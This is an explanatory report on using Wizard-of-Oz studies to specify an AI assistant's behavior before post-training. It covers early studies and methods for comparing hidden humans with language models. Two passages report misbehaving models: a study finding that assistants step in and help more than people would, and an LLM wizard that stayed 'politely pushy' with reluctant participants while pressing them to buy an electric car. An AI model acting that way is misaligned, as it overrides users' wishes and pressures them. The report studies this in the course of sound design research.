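# Wizard-of-Oz studies as a way to specify AI assistant behavior before training

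## What a Wizard-of-Oz study is and what it is meant to specify

In a Wizard-of-Oz study, participants use what they believe is an automated system while a hidden human, called the wizard, produces some or all of its responses. Researchers in human-computer interaction have used this method since the early 1970s, often to test systems that nobody could build yet. Before training an AI assistant, developers can use it to find out what people need from the assistant and to specify how it should behave.

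*The Wizard of Oz* (Green and Wei-Haas, 1985) includes an invented home-banking session that shows both sides of such an exchange. The participant's screen displays a welcome, then a menu with four choices: not sure, withdraw all of my money, log off, and none of the above. The participant picks the last one and, when prompted for a description, types "This is a stickup." After a pause, the screen displays a message that a stickup is not a legal operation, then a request to come to the bank for assistance.

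The wizard sits at a second computer, connected to the participant's by a cable, and sees each keystroke as the participant types. The menu is stored on a function key, so its lines go out a second or two apart. No key has a stored reply to a bank robber, so the wizard has to type one. The log shows 25 seconds between the participant's line and the reply, which the participant sees only as a slow response from the computer.

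The most useful part of the session is the participant's request for something outside the menu the designer had prepared. The log now contains a request that the finished program will have to meet somehow, and one person's guess at how.

How much the human does varies a good deal. In *The Wizard of Oz*, the wizard does everything himself. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025), the wizard joined designers on a video call under the name "Agent" with the camera off, watched their screens, and typed messages that Google's text-to-speech software read aloud. Some researchers also tell participants about the wizard beforehand, which changes the experiment, as one early case showed.

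### Origins and uses

The earliest example in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2024) is from 1971, when Erdmann and Neal used human simulation to test their idea for a self-service airline ticket kiosk. A better-known early example is IBM's "listening typewriter", described in *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter* (Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz, 1983). The study looked at how people would use a machine that turned dictation into text, before speech recognition was good enough to build one. Participants spoke into a microphone, and a skilled typist in another room typed what they said into a computer, which displayed the words in the system's vocabulary to the participant one at a time. Saying "nuts" erased the last word, and "nuts 5" erased the last five. Gould and colleagues concluded that people would probably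 compose letters at least as efficiently this way as by traditional methods.

Murray, Arnott and colleagues (1990) simulated much the same machine and got worse results. In *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor*, they replaced the ordinary typist with a machine-shorthand operator who could keep up with natural speech. Even so, participants in the first experiment composed only 7.9 words a minute, only 38% of the words they spoke reached the final document, and they rated the system worse than writing. In a second experiment, with 22 participants, the rate rose to 10.9 words a minute, about what Gould's inexperienced dictators had achieved, but the same people wrote 17.9 words a minute by hand. Murray and colleagues suspected that their crude editor was the cause, because people dictated a word or two at a time to avoid going back to make corrections. Another difference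 from Gould's study was that the participants were university students rather than office workers.

Each team's verdict on the future machine therefore depended on a typist, an editor and a particular group of people, so neither had measured speech recognition alone. Participants' beliefs about the system also changed the result. Murray and colleagues had told half of the first group about the human operator, and that half rated the system higher and were more impressed than the people who thought they were talking to a machine.

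The name "Wizard of Oz" came from Johns Hopkins University, where researchers had earlier called the approach the "experimenter in the loop" technique. According to Green and Wei-Haas, someone at a graduate seminar asked what would happen if the participant saw the experimenter behind the curtain, and Jeff Kelley, then a doctoral student, answered that this was what happened to Dorothy. Kelley (2018), in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, confirms that there was a curtain. Kelley (1984), in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications*, defined the "OZ paradigm" as a simulation that makes participants think a program understands English "as well as another human would", while the experimenter secretly intercepts the messages and supplies what the program cannot. Kelley used it to develop a calendar program, and Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984), at Digital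 Equipment Corporation, used it to develop an email interface.

Schlögl and colleagues describe three uses of the method in language technology. Designers use it to explore how a system should interact with people, researchers use it to collect language data, and engineers use it to test a component without building the rest of the system. Exploration seems to be the main reason people use the method. Of the 20 practitioners interviewed, 13 cited exploring new designs, 8 cited collecting data, and only 2 cited evaluating technology.

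*PAPEL* (2026) is an exploratory study. Five parent-preschooler pairs played with a toy kitchen. The parent could press a single button for help with teaching English, and the help in fact came from a wizard. The researchers already had ideas from interviews about what support parents wanted, and they used the sessions to see what further needs came up during play.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025) used a Wizard-of-Oz study to collect 2,148 customer-service dialogues from 179 participants, who each held twelve chats. The participant and wizard read the same scenario, such as a problem with an airline or a telecom provider, but their screens differed. Only the participant could end the chat. The wizard saw the mood in which it was supposed to end (negative, neutral or positive), which the participant could not see, and had to label every message with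 a strategy, such as "apology" or "request information", before sending it.

One of Murray's later experiments with the listening typewriter tested one component, a real program that interpreted editing commands. A human still did the speech recognition, so the experiment could test the program before a working speech recognizer was available. The program parsed 87.6% of the commands correctly.

### What a behavioral specification is

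A behavioral specification is a written description of how a model should act in particular situations. Developers use it to train or test the model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long specifications for their general assistants, but one for a narrower product can be a few pages.

The parents in *PAPEL* suggest what one rule might look like. One of them found it exhausting to keep the game going while working out how to teach, and so copied the assistant's phrases without thinking about it. Another, with better English, paid attention to the reasoning behind the suggestions. A designer who had watched both could write:

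> When a parent asks for help during a game, reply with one short sentence that the parent can say aloud to the child. Explain the reasoning only if the parent asks.

The rule specifies a situation, an action and a condition for doing more, so a reader can check a transcript against it. The designer chose to put the tired parent first and make the curious one ask for more, though nothing in the sessions required this.

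*Design by simulation* (1997), a handbook chapter on spoken dialogue systems, describes an "apparent paradox" in getting rules from a simulation. The wizard needs a detailed description of the future system to imitate it, but that description is one of the things the study should produce. The chapter recommends working in rounds. In the first round, the wizard has few restrictions and behaves much like a helpful person with a disguised voice. The transcripts suggest some limits on what the system will understand and say, and the wizard observes those limits in the next round. This process repeats until the simulation and the specification agree. According to the chapter, two or three rounds should be enough in practice.

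The wizard protocol, the written rules for what the wizard may know, do and say, is already a draft of the behavioral specification. The draft may not describe the eventual model, because a team can make the simulation and the document agree perfectly while both remain inaccurate about what the model will be like.

### How rules enter training

Language models first go through pretraining, where they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Developers teach it to do so in a later stage, called post-training, usually using some mixture of demonstrations, human preferences and written rules.

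A demonstration is an example of a desired response, written or performed by a human. Training on it makes the model more likely to respond similarly to similar requests. To use preferences, developers show people two responses to the same request and record which one they choose. In a common version, a second model learns to predict those choices and scores responses accordingly, and further training makes the assistant more likely to produce responses that score well. Written rules can be used with either method. A person, or very often another language model, checks draft responses against the rules. The verdicts can then serve as the score, or the corrected drafts can serve as demonstrations.

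Training a model directly on what the wizard typed, without first writing rules, can teach it the wrong behavior. For the customer-service corpus, Labat and colleagues told their wizards to steer some chats toward a bad ending and allowed them to use irony, miscomprehension and unhelpfulness, because they wanted examples of replies that a future system should learn to detect and avoid. A model that took every wizard turn as a demonstration would learn the irony along with the apologies. Even in a study with friendlier instructions, somebody has to decide which of the wizard's responses were good, and a specification records that person's reasons.

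### What "before training" means now

When Gould and Kelley ran their studies, no existing system could do the job they were simulating. The listening typewriter depended entirely on a human typist. Today, anyone planning an assistant has access to capable general models, so "before training" mostly means before post-training, when the model can already write and answer questions but hasn't been taught how this particular assistant should behave.

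*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) used a Wizard-of-Oz study to derive design goals for an assistant that speaks up unasked. Fourteen participants explored a data dashboard while thinking aloud, believing that an AI assistant was following along. The assistant was actually a researcher who watched the shared screen, listened, and sent messages through the Zoom chat. The researcher wrote some messages alone and based others on edited drafts from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Even with a model available to supply wording, the researcher still decided when and whether to interrupt, which was the focus of the study.

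The old argument for Wizard-of-Oz studies is weaker now that a developer can write instructions for an existing model and let people try it the same afternoon, with no hidden human. A study is worth running only if it offers something this quicker method does not.

### Four claims that have to hold

The step from a handful of sessions to the behavior of a trained assistant rests on a chain of claims:

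1. Participants reveal what they need.
2. The wizard resembles the future model in the respects that affect how participants act.
3. The sessions yield rules that also cover situations outside the sessions.
4. Training can make a model follow those rules.

The chain fails if any one of them fails, and they are open to quite different doubts.

A need is what would serve a user's goals on reflection and over time, as distinct from what the user asks for or likes in the moment. The exhausted parent clearly liked having a sentence to repeat. If that parent also hopes to get better at teaching English, a steady supply of ready-made sentences might help or get in the way, and one afternoon with a toy kitchen is too short to show which.

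How closely a wizard resembles a model depends on the capability gap, meaning any difference in what the two can do, in either direction. A wizard may need 25 seconds to produce a line that a current model would produce almost at once. A wizard who is unsure of an account balance would probably look it up or admit to not knowing, while a model may state a wrong figure with complete confidence. Participants who have only dealt with the wizard have had no chance to show how they would handle such an error.

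The banking log contains only one improvised answer to one joke, which isn't enough to establish a rule. A second wizard might have ignored the joke or called security. Someone has to decide after reading the log whether the program should play along, refuse or raise an alarm, and two careful readers could decide differently.

The claim about training is the newest of the four. When Kelley found that people phrased appointments in a way the calendar program did not recognize, he could add the phrase to its dictionary, and the program would then match it every time. Post-training only changes how likely a model is to respond in a given way, so the model may follow a rule in situations that resemble its training examples and break it in others. The early studies, on which much of the method's reputation rests, offer almost no evidence about whether training will produce the specified behavior,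 because the researchers wrote the rules directly into the program.

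## Two early studies that turned users' behavior into working software

Kelley's calendar program eventually ran without a wizard. The mail program from Digital Equipment Corporation kept a wizard in reserve, but its final version could interpret about three-quarters of users' commands by itself. Many Wizard-of-Oz studies never produce working software. The details of how these two teams built theirs matter for judging whether the same procedure would work with a trained language model.

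### Kelley's calendar program

Kelley wanted business professionals with little or no computer experience to be able to manage their appointments by typing ordinary English. He built a program for this, called CAL, in six steps.

Kelley began by interviewing 23 professionals about how they kept their calendars, and found more variety than he had expected. Well over half had more than one calendar, two had as many as six, and the share of appointments they later changed ranged from about 2 percent to about 80 percent. A programmer might easily require an ending time for every appointment, but the interviewees would not accept that, and some refused to think about when a meeting would end until it was close.

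In the second step, Kelley wrote the functions that handle the appointment database. In the third, he played the whole system himself, with no language processing in place, and collected what people typed. In the fourth, he used those messages to write a first language processor, which worked out each request by looking for words and phrases in its dictionaries, without parsing sentences.

Most of the development happened in the fifth step. Fifteen people, each in one session of about an hour, had to enter at least ten of their own appointments for the coming two weeks. Kelley sat in another room at a terminal that copied every keystroke, and intervened only when the program made a mistake. If a participant never tried to change or look up an appointment, Kelley called on the intercom with an invented reason to do so, such as that a Bob Jones wanted to move his three o'clock meeting to Thursday.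 After each session he extended the dictionaries and the code to cover what that person had typed. He also ran a collection of difficult inputs from earlier sessions through the new version to check that the changes had not broken anything.

By the end he rarely had to step in. For the sixth step he brought in six new people, stopped intervening and made no changes between sessions. This report calls them held-out participants, meaning people whose sessions are used only to test the system, not to build it.

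### How 97 percent becomes 86 percent

The six people described 87 appointments. Kelley put the program's success rate between 86 and 97 percent, depending on what counts as an error.

| What counts as an error | New errors | Total errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stored a wrong appointment | 3 | 3 of 87 | 97% |
| It stored a wrong appointment, but the user noticed and corrected it | 2 | 5 of 87 | 94% |
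| It detected a problem and gave up | 2 | 7 of 87 | 92% |
| It misread something, but cleared the matter up by questioning the user | 5 | 12 of 87 | 86% |

All three errors in the top row, and so the entire 3 percent, came from one of only six participants, who typed times without a colon ("630" for "6:30"). Kelley blamed the program because a human reader would have understood the times.

He was less sure about the bottom row, since a competent secretary would also have asked. For that reason, 92 percent is probably the fairest single figure, but choosing it means deciding that a calendar program *should* ask when in doubt. That decision about behavior can't be derived from the log. Questions also make more work for the user. Storing an appointment took 1.68 messages on average.

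The paper's abstract gives this range as the success rate for "storage and retrieval requests", but the calculation uses only stored appointments. The percentages exclude the 32 calendar displays that the same six people requested and the 36 changes they started to old appointments.

### The flattening curve as a stopping rule

Kelley had worried that the fifth step might never end, because each new person might bring new ways of saying things. So he plotted the number of words in the program's dictionary against the number of words participants had used. The first participant used 55 different words. The second used 40, 22 of them new. After ten sessions the curve was nearly flat, and across the development and test sessions a typical participant used only one or two words that nobody else did. Looking back in 2018, Kelley put the plateau at 16 trials rather than ten, but the difference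 matters little in practice.

Interview researchers stop collecting data when new sessions yield almost nothing new, a point they call saturation. This rule is attractive because they don't have to guess in advance how many people to recruit, but it is easy to conclude too much from reaching saturation.

A flat curve is evidence about common behavior, but less common phrases may still be missing. If one person in ten would use a certain phrase, the chance that none of 15 participants uses it is 0.9^15, or about 21 percent. For a phrase that one person in twenty would use, the chance is 46 percent. In Kelley's test, one of the six new people entered dates in the form "July 15 to 29", which none of the development participants had typed, and the program could not handle it.

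The curve may also have flattened early for reasons that no longer apply. An earlier study had found that people solving problems with each other shared very little vocabulary. Kelley offered two explanations for the difference: keeping a calendar is a familiar task, and people who think they are addressing a machine may avoid unusual words. Someone who has used a modern chatbot has much less reason to avoid them.

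A team writing behavioral rules for an AI assistant also faces the difficulty of deciding what to count. Kelley could count words because a missing word could make his program fail. The team would have to count situations that call for a rule, and the number depends on how finely it divides them. One session in the toy kitchen is enough to cover a broad situation such as "the parent asks for help." But a thousand sessions may not include a parent who says that the child has just swallowed a plastic pea, and the assistant still needs a rule for that.

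Wixon, who worked on the mail program, later recommended a different stopping rule in *The Unfulfilled Promise of Usability Engineering* (2011). Wixon advised agreeing on measurable goals with the product team at the start, such as people finishing a certain task within a set time and with no more than a set number of errors. The team tests a prototype against those goals, fixes what fails and stops when it passes. This seems the safer rule for deciding that a product is good enough, because a dictionary can stop growing while the program still fails too often. A team could well use saturation too, since it is better suited to deciding when more sessions are no longer worth running.

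### The mail program at Digital

Good, Whiteside and colleagues (1984) set themselves a harder test, with 67 participants who had never used electronic mail. Most had used a computer for less than a year or not at all. The program offered no help, menus, manual or instruction. Participants received a sheet with eight tasks, such as getting rid of any memo about morale, and had to type whatever commands seemed natural. The team worded the sheet to avoid suggesting commands.

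If the parser, which interpreted commands, recognized what a participant typed, the program responded directly. If not, the wizard had to decide quickly whether the command was simple enough for software to plausibly handle. If so, the wizard typed an equivalent command that the parser accepted, and the participant saw it succeed. Otherwise the participant got an error message, so the wizard was imitating a somewhat better parser rather than a helpful human.

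The team studied the logs afterwards and looked for general changes that would cover many commands at once, rather than turning these quick decisions into rules. People who wanted message 3 might type "#3" or "memo 3", so the team wrote a flexible rule for naming messages instead of adding each phrase separately. Some cases took much more work. The original program used "send" for new messages and "forward" for passing on old ones, but participants mostly used "send" for both. One typed "send good 16" to forward message 16 to Mike Good. The team eventually needed a complex set of rules to interpret most such commands.

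To measure the result, Good and colleagues pooled everything the participants had typed and removed repeated attempts, commands copied from the instructions and answers to the program's prompts, which left 1,070 commands. The first parser could interpret 78 of these correctly (7 percent), and the final parser, with 30 changes, could interpret 816 (76 percent).

A few of the changes did most of the work:

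| Change to the parser | Share of all commands that needed it |
|---|---|
| Accept the three most common synonyms for each command or term | 33% |
| Accept a message's sender, subject or other heading as its name | 26% |
| Accept forms such as "memo 3" and "#3" | 20% |
| Accept more of the heading than necessary | 16% |
| Accept the word "memos" | 15% |
| Accept the fourth and fifth most common synonyms | 5% |
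| Accept "Mr.", "Mrs." and "Ms." in an address | under 0.5% |

The shares overlap because 399 of the 816 commands needed more than one change. For example, "Discard memo 5" needs both the synonym for "delete" and the flexible way of naming a message. So 33 percent of the commands would have failed without synonyms, but adding synonyms alone would not have made all of them work.

The synonyms are also the best evidence in either study for watching people before designing. The team had taken its original command names from existing mail systems, but participants chose those names only 26 percent of the time, and no participant typed the team's name for the most frequently used command.

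### Why the study reports 3 and 80 percent as well as 7 and 76

Good and colleagues give a second pair of figures, which measure something different from the first pair. The first version of the software recognized 3 percent of its average user's commands, and the last version recognized 80 percent.

The 7 and 76 percent come from running one fixed pool of commands through two parsers, so only the parser differs. The 3 and 80 percent come from different people using different versions, and each person's rate covers everything that person typed, including repeats that the team removed from the pool. Repeats probably explain part of the gap between 3 and 7 percent, since repeated attempts add failures quickly. One participant using the earliest parser tried "morale", "destroy morale memo", "erase morale memo", "throw away memo" and "clear morale memo", and failed every time. The rates for the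 last version also include answers to prompts, many of which were presumably easy to interpret.

The 80 percent figure is better evidence of how a newcomer would fare. The pool of 1,070 includes the commands that inspired the changes, so a high score on it partly measures how well the team fitted its own data. People who used the last version typed their commands after the team had finished it, but they worked through the same eight tasks as everyone before them, and the team conceded that different tasks might have produced a different interface. Kelley's six participants brought their own appointments, which made the test of his program less predictable.

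### What carries over to a trained model

Both programs succeeded under three conditions: the subject was narrow, the developers could edit the software one rule at a time, and they tested their changes on real input as they went. Only some of these conditions hold for a trained language model.

The narrow subject is partly a choice. Kelley later called the single context of calendar-keeping the "key enabling factor" because it limited what people were likely to say. Good and colleagues advised using their full method only for fairly small problems that participants already know from ordinary life, and left open whether it would work for a larger system. A company can still build an assistant for one job. But Kelley's program failed when a message fell outside its subject, whereas a language model will usually produce a fluent answer. Users soon discover this, so the specification also has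 to cover what they do with the assistant beyond its intended job.

The rule-by-rule editing used in these studies does not carry over to post-training a language model. When Good's team added "erase" as a synonym for "delete", they knew which commands the change would affect. Even hand-written rules can conflict, though. Kelley's program accepted a lower-case L as the digit 1, because some typewriters had no 1, and it also separated numbers from words that ran together. Together, these rules garbled an entry about having a computer signed out, but Kelley could find both and see why they conflicted. Post-training adjusts numbers that the model uses for all its responses, so examples meant to change one behavior can alter another, and nobody can trace the cause by reading the model. Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about robots, describing language models as "black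 box modules" that researchers plug in to get a complete system quickly.

Testing after each change is still useful with a trained assistant, and it matters more. After every round of training, developers need a larger version of Kelley's collection of difficult old inputs. The results are harder to check because a stored appointment is right or wrong, but somebody has to judge whether an assistant interrupted at a good moment. The same model may also respond differently the next time. Old inputs are harder to reuse, too. Most mail commands make sense by themselves, so the team could run them through any version of the parser. In a chat, a user's message responds to what the assistant just said, and a new model might not have prompted it. Live sessions with held-out participants avoid this problem, and a team can run them with a trained model much as Kelley did with his program.

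Both studies are also limited in what they can show about users' needs. The simulations taught the developers how people phrase requests. The developers chose the program's functions using other sources, which were interviews in Kelley's study and existing systems and the sheet of eight tasks in the mail study. Good and colleagues write that their method "is not intended to determine the functionality of a system". The sessions did give a few hints about functionality, as when participants tried to recall messages they had already sent. But a team that wants Wizard-of-Oz sessions to reveal what an assistant is for would be relying on the method for more than its two best-known successes did.

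### Studies that never replace the wizard

Kelley's procedure ends only when code has fully replaced the wizard. Thill (2026), in *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*, argues that research on human-robot interaction has largely lost sight of this. In the original method, the human stood in for the hardest part of a system, and the sessions supplied the data for replacing that human bit by bit with code. Researchers could check each replacement, since performance should not drop when code takes over part of the wizard's job. Thill objects that researchers in social robotics have a human simulate abilities that nobody knows how to build, such as working out what another person believes. Because the field assumes that social robots are coming anyway, researchers can study how people react to an imaginary robot and leave others to build it.

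Thill argues a position without counting studies, but an older review by Riek gives it some support. Of 54 Wizard-of-Oz experiments with robots published from 2001 to 2011, only 13 (24.1 percent) reported using the method iteratively. Some teams may have iterated without reporting it, but if the method's original purpose has been lost, that happened before large language models arrived. Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) add in *Users and Wizards in Conversations* that researchers often throw away the wizard's data after a study.

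*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots with language models and describes the Wizard-of-Oz technique as still prevalent, though it cites only six examples. In some of these studies, the human wizard has a new role and is there partly to cover for an unreliable model. Results from such a study describe the model and the human together, so a product that ships without the human may behave quite differently.

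The one exception Thill can think of reverses the roles. In *Scarecrows in Oz*, Williams, Matuszek and colleagues (2023) propose using language models as temporary stand-ins for parts of a robot that researchers have yet to develop. They expect that at least some of these stand-ins will eventually have to be replaced by properly designed parts.

In *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* (2018), Senft had a human supervisor teach a robot to support children in an educational game. The robot learned from the supervisor's guidance during the sessions and gradually acted more on its own. Its behavior and educational outcomes were eventually similar to those of a robot fully controlled by a human, and both robots improved measures of the children's play by 10 to 30 percent compared with a passive robot. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues published the method in *Teaching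 robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019) and argued that it suits a wide range of difficult interactions.

Senft's robot is a closer precedent for a trained assistant than either program from 1984, because it learned its behavior rather than following hand-written rules. However, it had to learn only one game, and a supervisor could correct it while it learned. When a team runs its sessions first, then writes a specification and trains a model, the wizard's work ends before the training begins. If the team never tests the trained model with new people, it skips the step in which Kelley found out whether his program worked.

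## Choosing between a hidden human, an existing model and other ways to learn what users need

A team that wants to follow Kelley's procedure must first decide whether to start with a hidden human or with an alternative that existing models now make possible.

### What a valid simulation requires

Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Simulating speech systems*, reviewed early simulations and suggested a general method for running them. Riek later used their criteria, among others, to assess robot studies. The preconditions associated with their work appear in *Design by simulation* in roughly this form:

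1. A person must be able to play the system, which has to be "capable of being imitated realistically, given human limitations".
2. Before the sessions, the team must be able to "formulate a detailed specification of how the future system is expected to behave".
3. The task must let the wizard keep up the illusion of being a computer.

The chapter's example of a human limitation is heavy database work, which takes too long to do by hand. When a wizard simulates a language model, the difficulty is more often matching the model's speed and breadth. A wizard can't summarize a forty-page contract in seconds, but can easily decide whether a parent with a toy kitchen wants help right now.

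It used to be easy for a wizard to pass as a machine in text. The chapter suggests little more than releasing the wizard's words a line at a time, so that the typing speed doesn't show. People now expect a machine to write quickly, so a wizard who composes two paragraphs by hand is too slow to be convincing. In *On LLM Wizards* (Fang, Bravo and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 chatted with people under the name Jamie, and many of them recognized it as a bot because it typed faster than a human could.

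The requirement for a specification is the hardest to meet. According to the chapter, the wizard often needs a more detailed one than the programmers do. A wizard who plays a speech recognizer should mishear words as often as the real one will, and in the same way, but descriptions of recognizers rarely list the kinds of errors they make. Nobody can list a future language model's errors, and people imitate such errors badly even when they know about them. Of the robot experiments that Riek reviewed, 90.7 percent restricted what the wizard could produce, but only 11 percent restricted what the wizard could recognize, so most of the robots had few limits on their understanding beyond the wizard's own.

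### How far repeated rounds solve the circularity

The chapter's "apparent paradox" is that the study requires a specification beforehand but is also supposed to produce one. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020) describes a similar "chicken and egg problem" for training data. Developers want data from the setting where people will use the system, but that setting doesn't exist until they have trained and released the system. A wizard can temporarily stand in for the system, but somebody then has to decide what the wizard should do.

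*Design by simulation* recommends two or three rounds, which may not be enough. The chapter also predicts that a really good dialogue manager, the component that chooses the system's next move, would take many rounds, and says that most experimenters on a tight schedule can hope for at most two. The recommendation seems to reflect project budgets as much as any evidence that two or three rounds are enough.

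Each new round brings in new participants, so the team keeps learning what people ask for and how they react. But the team learns nothing new about the future system if the same wizard keeps following rules drawn from the previous round. To learn about the system, the team has to use some real part of it in the sessions. The chapter allows for this with its "bionic wizard", a human who gains a new piece of hardware or software at each round, and Kelley did it by adding code. A team building on a language model can do it on the first day because the model already exists, which is the best reason to consider something other than a fully human wizard.

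### Five ways to learn what users need

A *prompted prototype* is an existing language model that a team instructs to act like the planned assistant, without new training. An *LLM wizard* is a large language model that takes the wizard's place in a study. Both can run on the same software, but they differ in purpose. A prompted prototype is a first draft of the product, while Fang and colleagues use an LLM wizard to draw out reactions to some other system that doesn't exist yet. This distinction mostly disappears when the planned product is itself a chat assistant.

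| Method | What it reveals | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden human | Reactions to behavior that no current model shows | A trained wizard in every session, and software for the wizard | How people handle a real model's speed and errors |
| Prompted prototype | How people use a real model, mistakes included | Writing and revising the instructions | Behavior the model doesn't show |
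| Human who edits a model's drafts | Which replies a person would stop or change | A wizard and a working model in every session | How people handle the errors that the human removes |
| LLM wizard | Reactions from many more people | Checking the model before people meet it | Whether a different system would get the same reactions |
| Interviews or usage logs | People's goals and past habits, or their real requests | Interviewers' time, or access to private data | Reactions to an assistant that doesn't exist yet |

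Using a hidden human can take more work than it seems. All 20 practitioners whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed had used software they built themselves, and one estimated that getting a stable version took a month or more. Nine said that delays caused by the wizard were a problem. Designers of commercial telephone systems said that they used the method only sporadically, and that short schedules often ruled it out. *Researching interactions between humans and machines* describes wizard studies as better suited to labs and small samples, but makes an exception for text chatbots, which are easy to run online.

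Free tools have made Wizard-of-Oz studies cheaper to set up. Brüggemeier and Lalone (2019), in *WoS*, published an open-source kit for simulating a smart speaker with a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer. They give a good reason for using it instead of a real speaker: people adapt to the errors of existing machines, so recordings of people using them show what those people have learned to put up with. But their own sample session shows how a wizard can bring the same errors back. The participant asks for "We Will Rock You" by the Rolling Stones, though the song is by Queen. The wizard picks a stored apology, and the participant adapts to the wizard's idea of a smart speaker by trying again with the words "the song" and "the band" added. A current model would probably have mentioned Queen.

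A prompted prototype avoids that mistake because its limits are real. It can also be frustrating to build. Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro (2025) point out in *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* that a model's abilities in a specialized field are hard to know beforehand, and that the same input can produce different outputs. The finished assistant will probably have these problems too, so it is useful to run into them early.

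The more serious risk is that the team starts to treat the model's habits as normal. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared when people and language models step in to help, and concluded that the models help too much. Fifty people played teachers and watched a simulated student reason through brain teasers. Half uncovered the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt at any point. The other half read all of it first, then said whether and when they would have stepped in. The models judged the same reasoning. A team that had only watched a model help might never ask whether it should have waited. Because the student was simulated, the comparison can't show whether a real student would have preferred the human timing.

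### A human who edits the model's drafts

Gmeiner and colleagues used several of these methods in sequence. They started from the hidden-human study in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, which found that well-chosen questions and help with planning and sketching led designers to more feasible designs. They used these findings to set goals for SocraBot, an assistant built on GPT-4o that watches a designer's screen, listens, and offers unprompted questions or advice. The test task was to design an engine mounting bracket.

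The team first replayed recordings of earlier sessions and had the model generate messages at chosen moments. This made it easy to compare instructions and showed that one long set was too complicated for the model to follow, so they split it into shorter sets for reflective questions, design suggestions and software tips. Because a person in a recording can't react to a new message, the team also ran live sessions in which a human approved or overrode the model's messages before the designer saw them.

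In the live sessions, the model often misinterpreted what the designer was doing. The team then had it interpret the situation in one step and write the message in another, and gave the human more ways to intervene. They report more targeted messages and measurably better designs after these changes. A purely human wizard would probably not have exposed this fault, because a person watching someone design a bracket usually understands what the designer is doing.

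The drawback of editing is that participants see a better assistant than the one the team has. The drafts that the human rejects are therefore some of the most valuable data, and the team should keep them along with the reasons for rejecting them. The dashboard study that used edited GPT-4o drafts also combined a hidden human with an existing model.

### Interviews and usage logs

Interviews, which Kelley used before writing any code, are still the cheapest way to learn what people are trying to achieve. They work less well for habits people don't notice in themselves. For example, few people could say how long a pause has to be before they welcome an interruption.

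A team can learn what customers want from call-center transcripts, but the transcripts are a poor guide to how customers will phrase their requests to a machine. In *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems*, Fraser and Gilbert (1991) analyzed 100 flight inquiries between humans and used them as the basis for scenarios in 100 simulated inquiries. Participants in the simulations were told nothing about the service but concluded that they were talking to a computer. Their language differed significantly from that of the human callers and was generally easier for a computer to analyze.

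Logs from an existing chatbot avoid this mismatch and contain users' own requests rather than ones researchers invented. But they miss needs that users don't express, and people stop asking for things the chatbot does badly. Reading the logs is still a sensible first step for a team that already has a product, because it shows which situations are common enough to study.

### Testing an LLM wizard before people meet it

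Fang and colleagues tested in two stages whether a model could safely play the wizard. The imagined product was a chatbot that persuades people to make choices such as buying an electric car.

In the first stage, GPT-4 played both the wizard, named Jamie, and a simulated participant named Leslie in 131 conversations of 25 messages each. The team varied whether Jamie admitted to being a bot, the characters' demographic profiles, whether each character disclosed theirs, how specific Jamie's instructions were, and the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's wording is. Software then scored the messages for toxicity, sentiment, repetition and readability, and listed the topics they covered.

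None of Jamie's messages counted as toxic, and Jamie's tone did not depend on Leslie's demographic profile. But Jamie became more repetitive as conversations went on. The average similarity in meaning between its consecutive messages rose from 0.53 in the first third of a conversation to 0.66 in the last. Jamie was also more repetitive when instructed to pursue a goal than when instructed simply to chat. The readability score fell from about 0.53 at the default temperature to 0.15 at the highest.

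For the second stage, the team chose the settings that had worked best and recruited 56 people in the United States who could drive but had no electric car. Jamie tried to persuade them to get one. On average, the participants rated the quality of the conversation at 4.42 out of 5 and their rapport with Jamie at 4.40.

Two experts then read 25 conversations from each stage. In the conversations with people, they found two faults that the automatic scores missed. When someone was clearly reluctant, Jamie stayed "politely pushy" and never suggested a compromise such as leasing. It also assumed that people could charge a car at home overnight, and it showed little empathy when they said that electric cars cost too much. Newer models have overtaken GPT-4, so these exact faults may be out of date, but the stage at which faults appeared is more important. The simulation was good at exposing repetition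 and garbled text, while the faults that a behavioral specification would most need to address appeared when real people had reasons to say no.

This may be because the simulated participants were more positive than the real ones. On a scale from -1 to 1, the simulated participants' messages had an average sentiment of 0.71, compared with 0.26 for the real participants. The comparison is rough because the first stage also included other topics and casual chats, but a participant that is nearly always cheerful is a weak test of how an assistant handles reluctance.

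Simulated users are older than language models. *The Oz of Wizard* (2009) proposed that name for studies that test a real robot on simulated people, and distinguished careful models of human behavior from simple placeholders. *Lifelong Personalization via Gaussian Process Modeling for Long-Term HRI* defends simulated students as a better starting point for designing a tutoring robot, but acknowledges that real students behave unpredictably and often can't explain why. Leslie was probably closer to a placeholder. A placeholder is good enough for catching a wizard that repeats itself, and a team can run that check overnight, but the team shouldn't base rules about people's needs on what Leslie said.

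Fang and colleagues found that people will hold a conversation with an LLM wizard and mostly enjoy it. They also conclude that an LLM wizard can draw out users' attitudes and behavior as a human wizard would, but their results don't establish this because neither stage of the study included a human wizard.

### Replacing the human module by module

*NexOz*, by Menten, Rovelo Ruiz and Vanacken, describes a way to avoid making a permanent choice between these methods. It came out of a four-year project, begun in 2021, on an assistant for factory workers who assemble products by hand. Waiting for every AI component to be ready would have delayed everyone else, so a human did the work of the missing ones.

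The method depends on fixing the format of messages between components early. The wizard's software sends messages in the same format the future component will use, so the rest of the system works the same way with either. The team can then replace one component without rebuilding the others.

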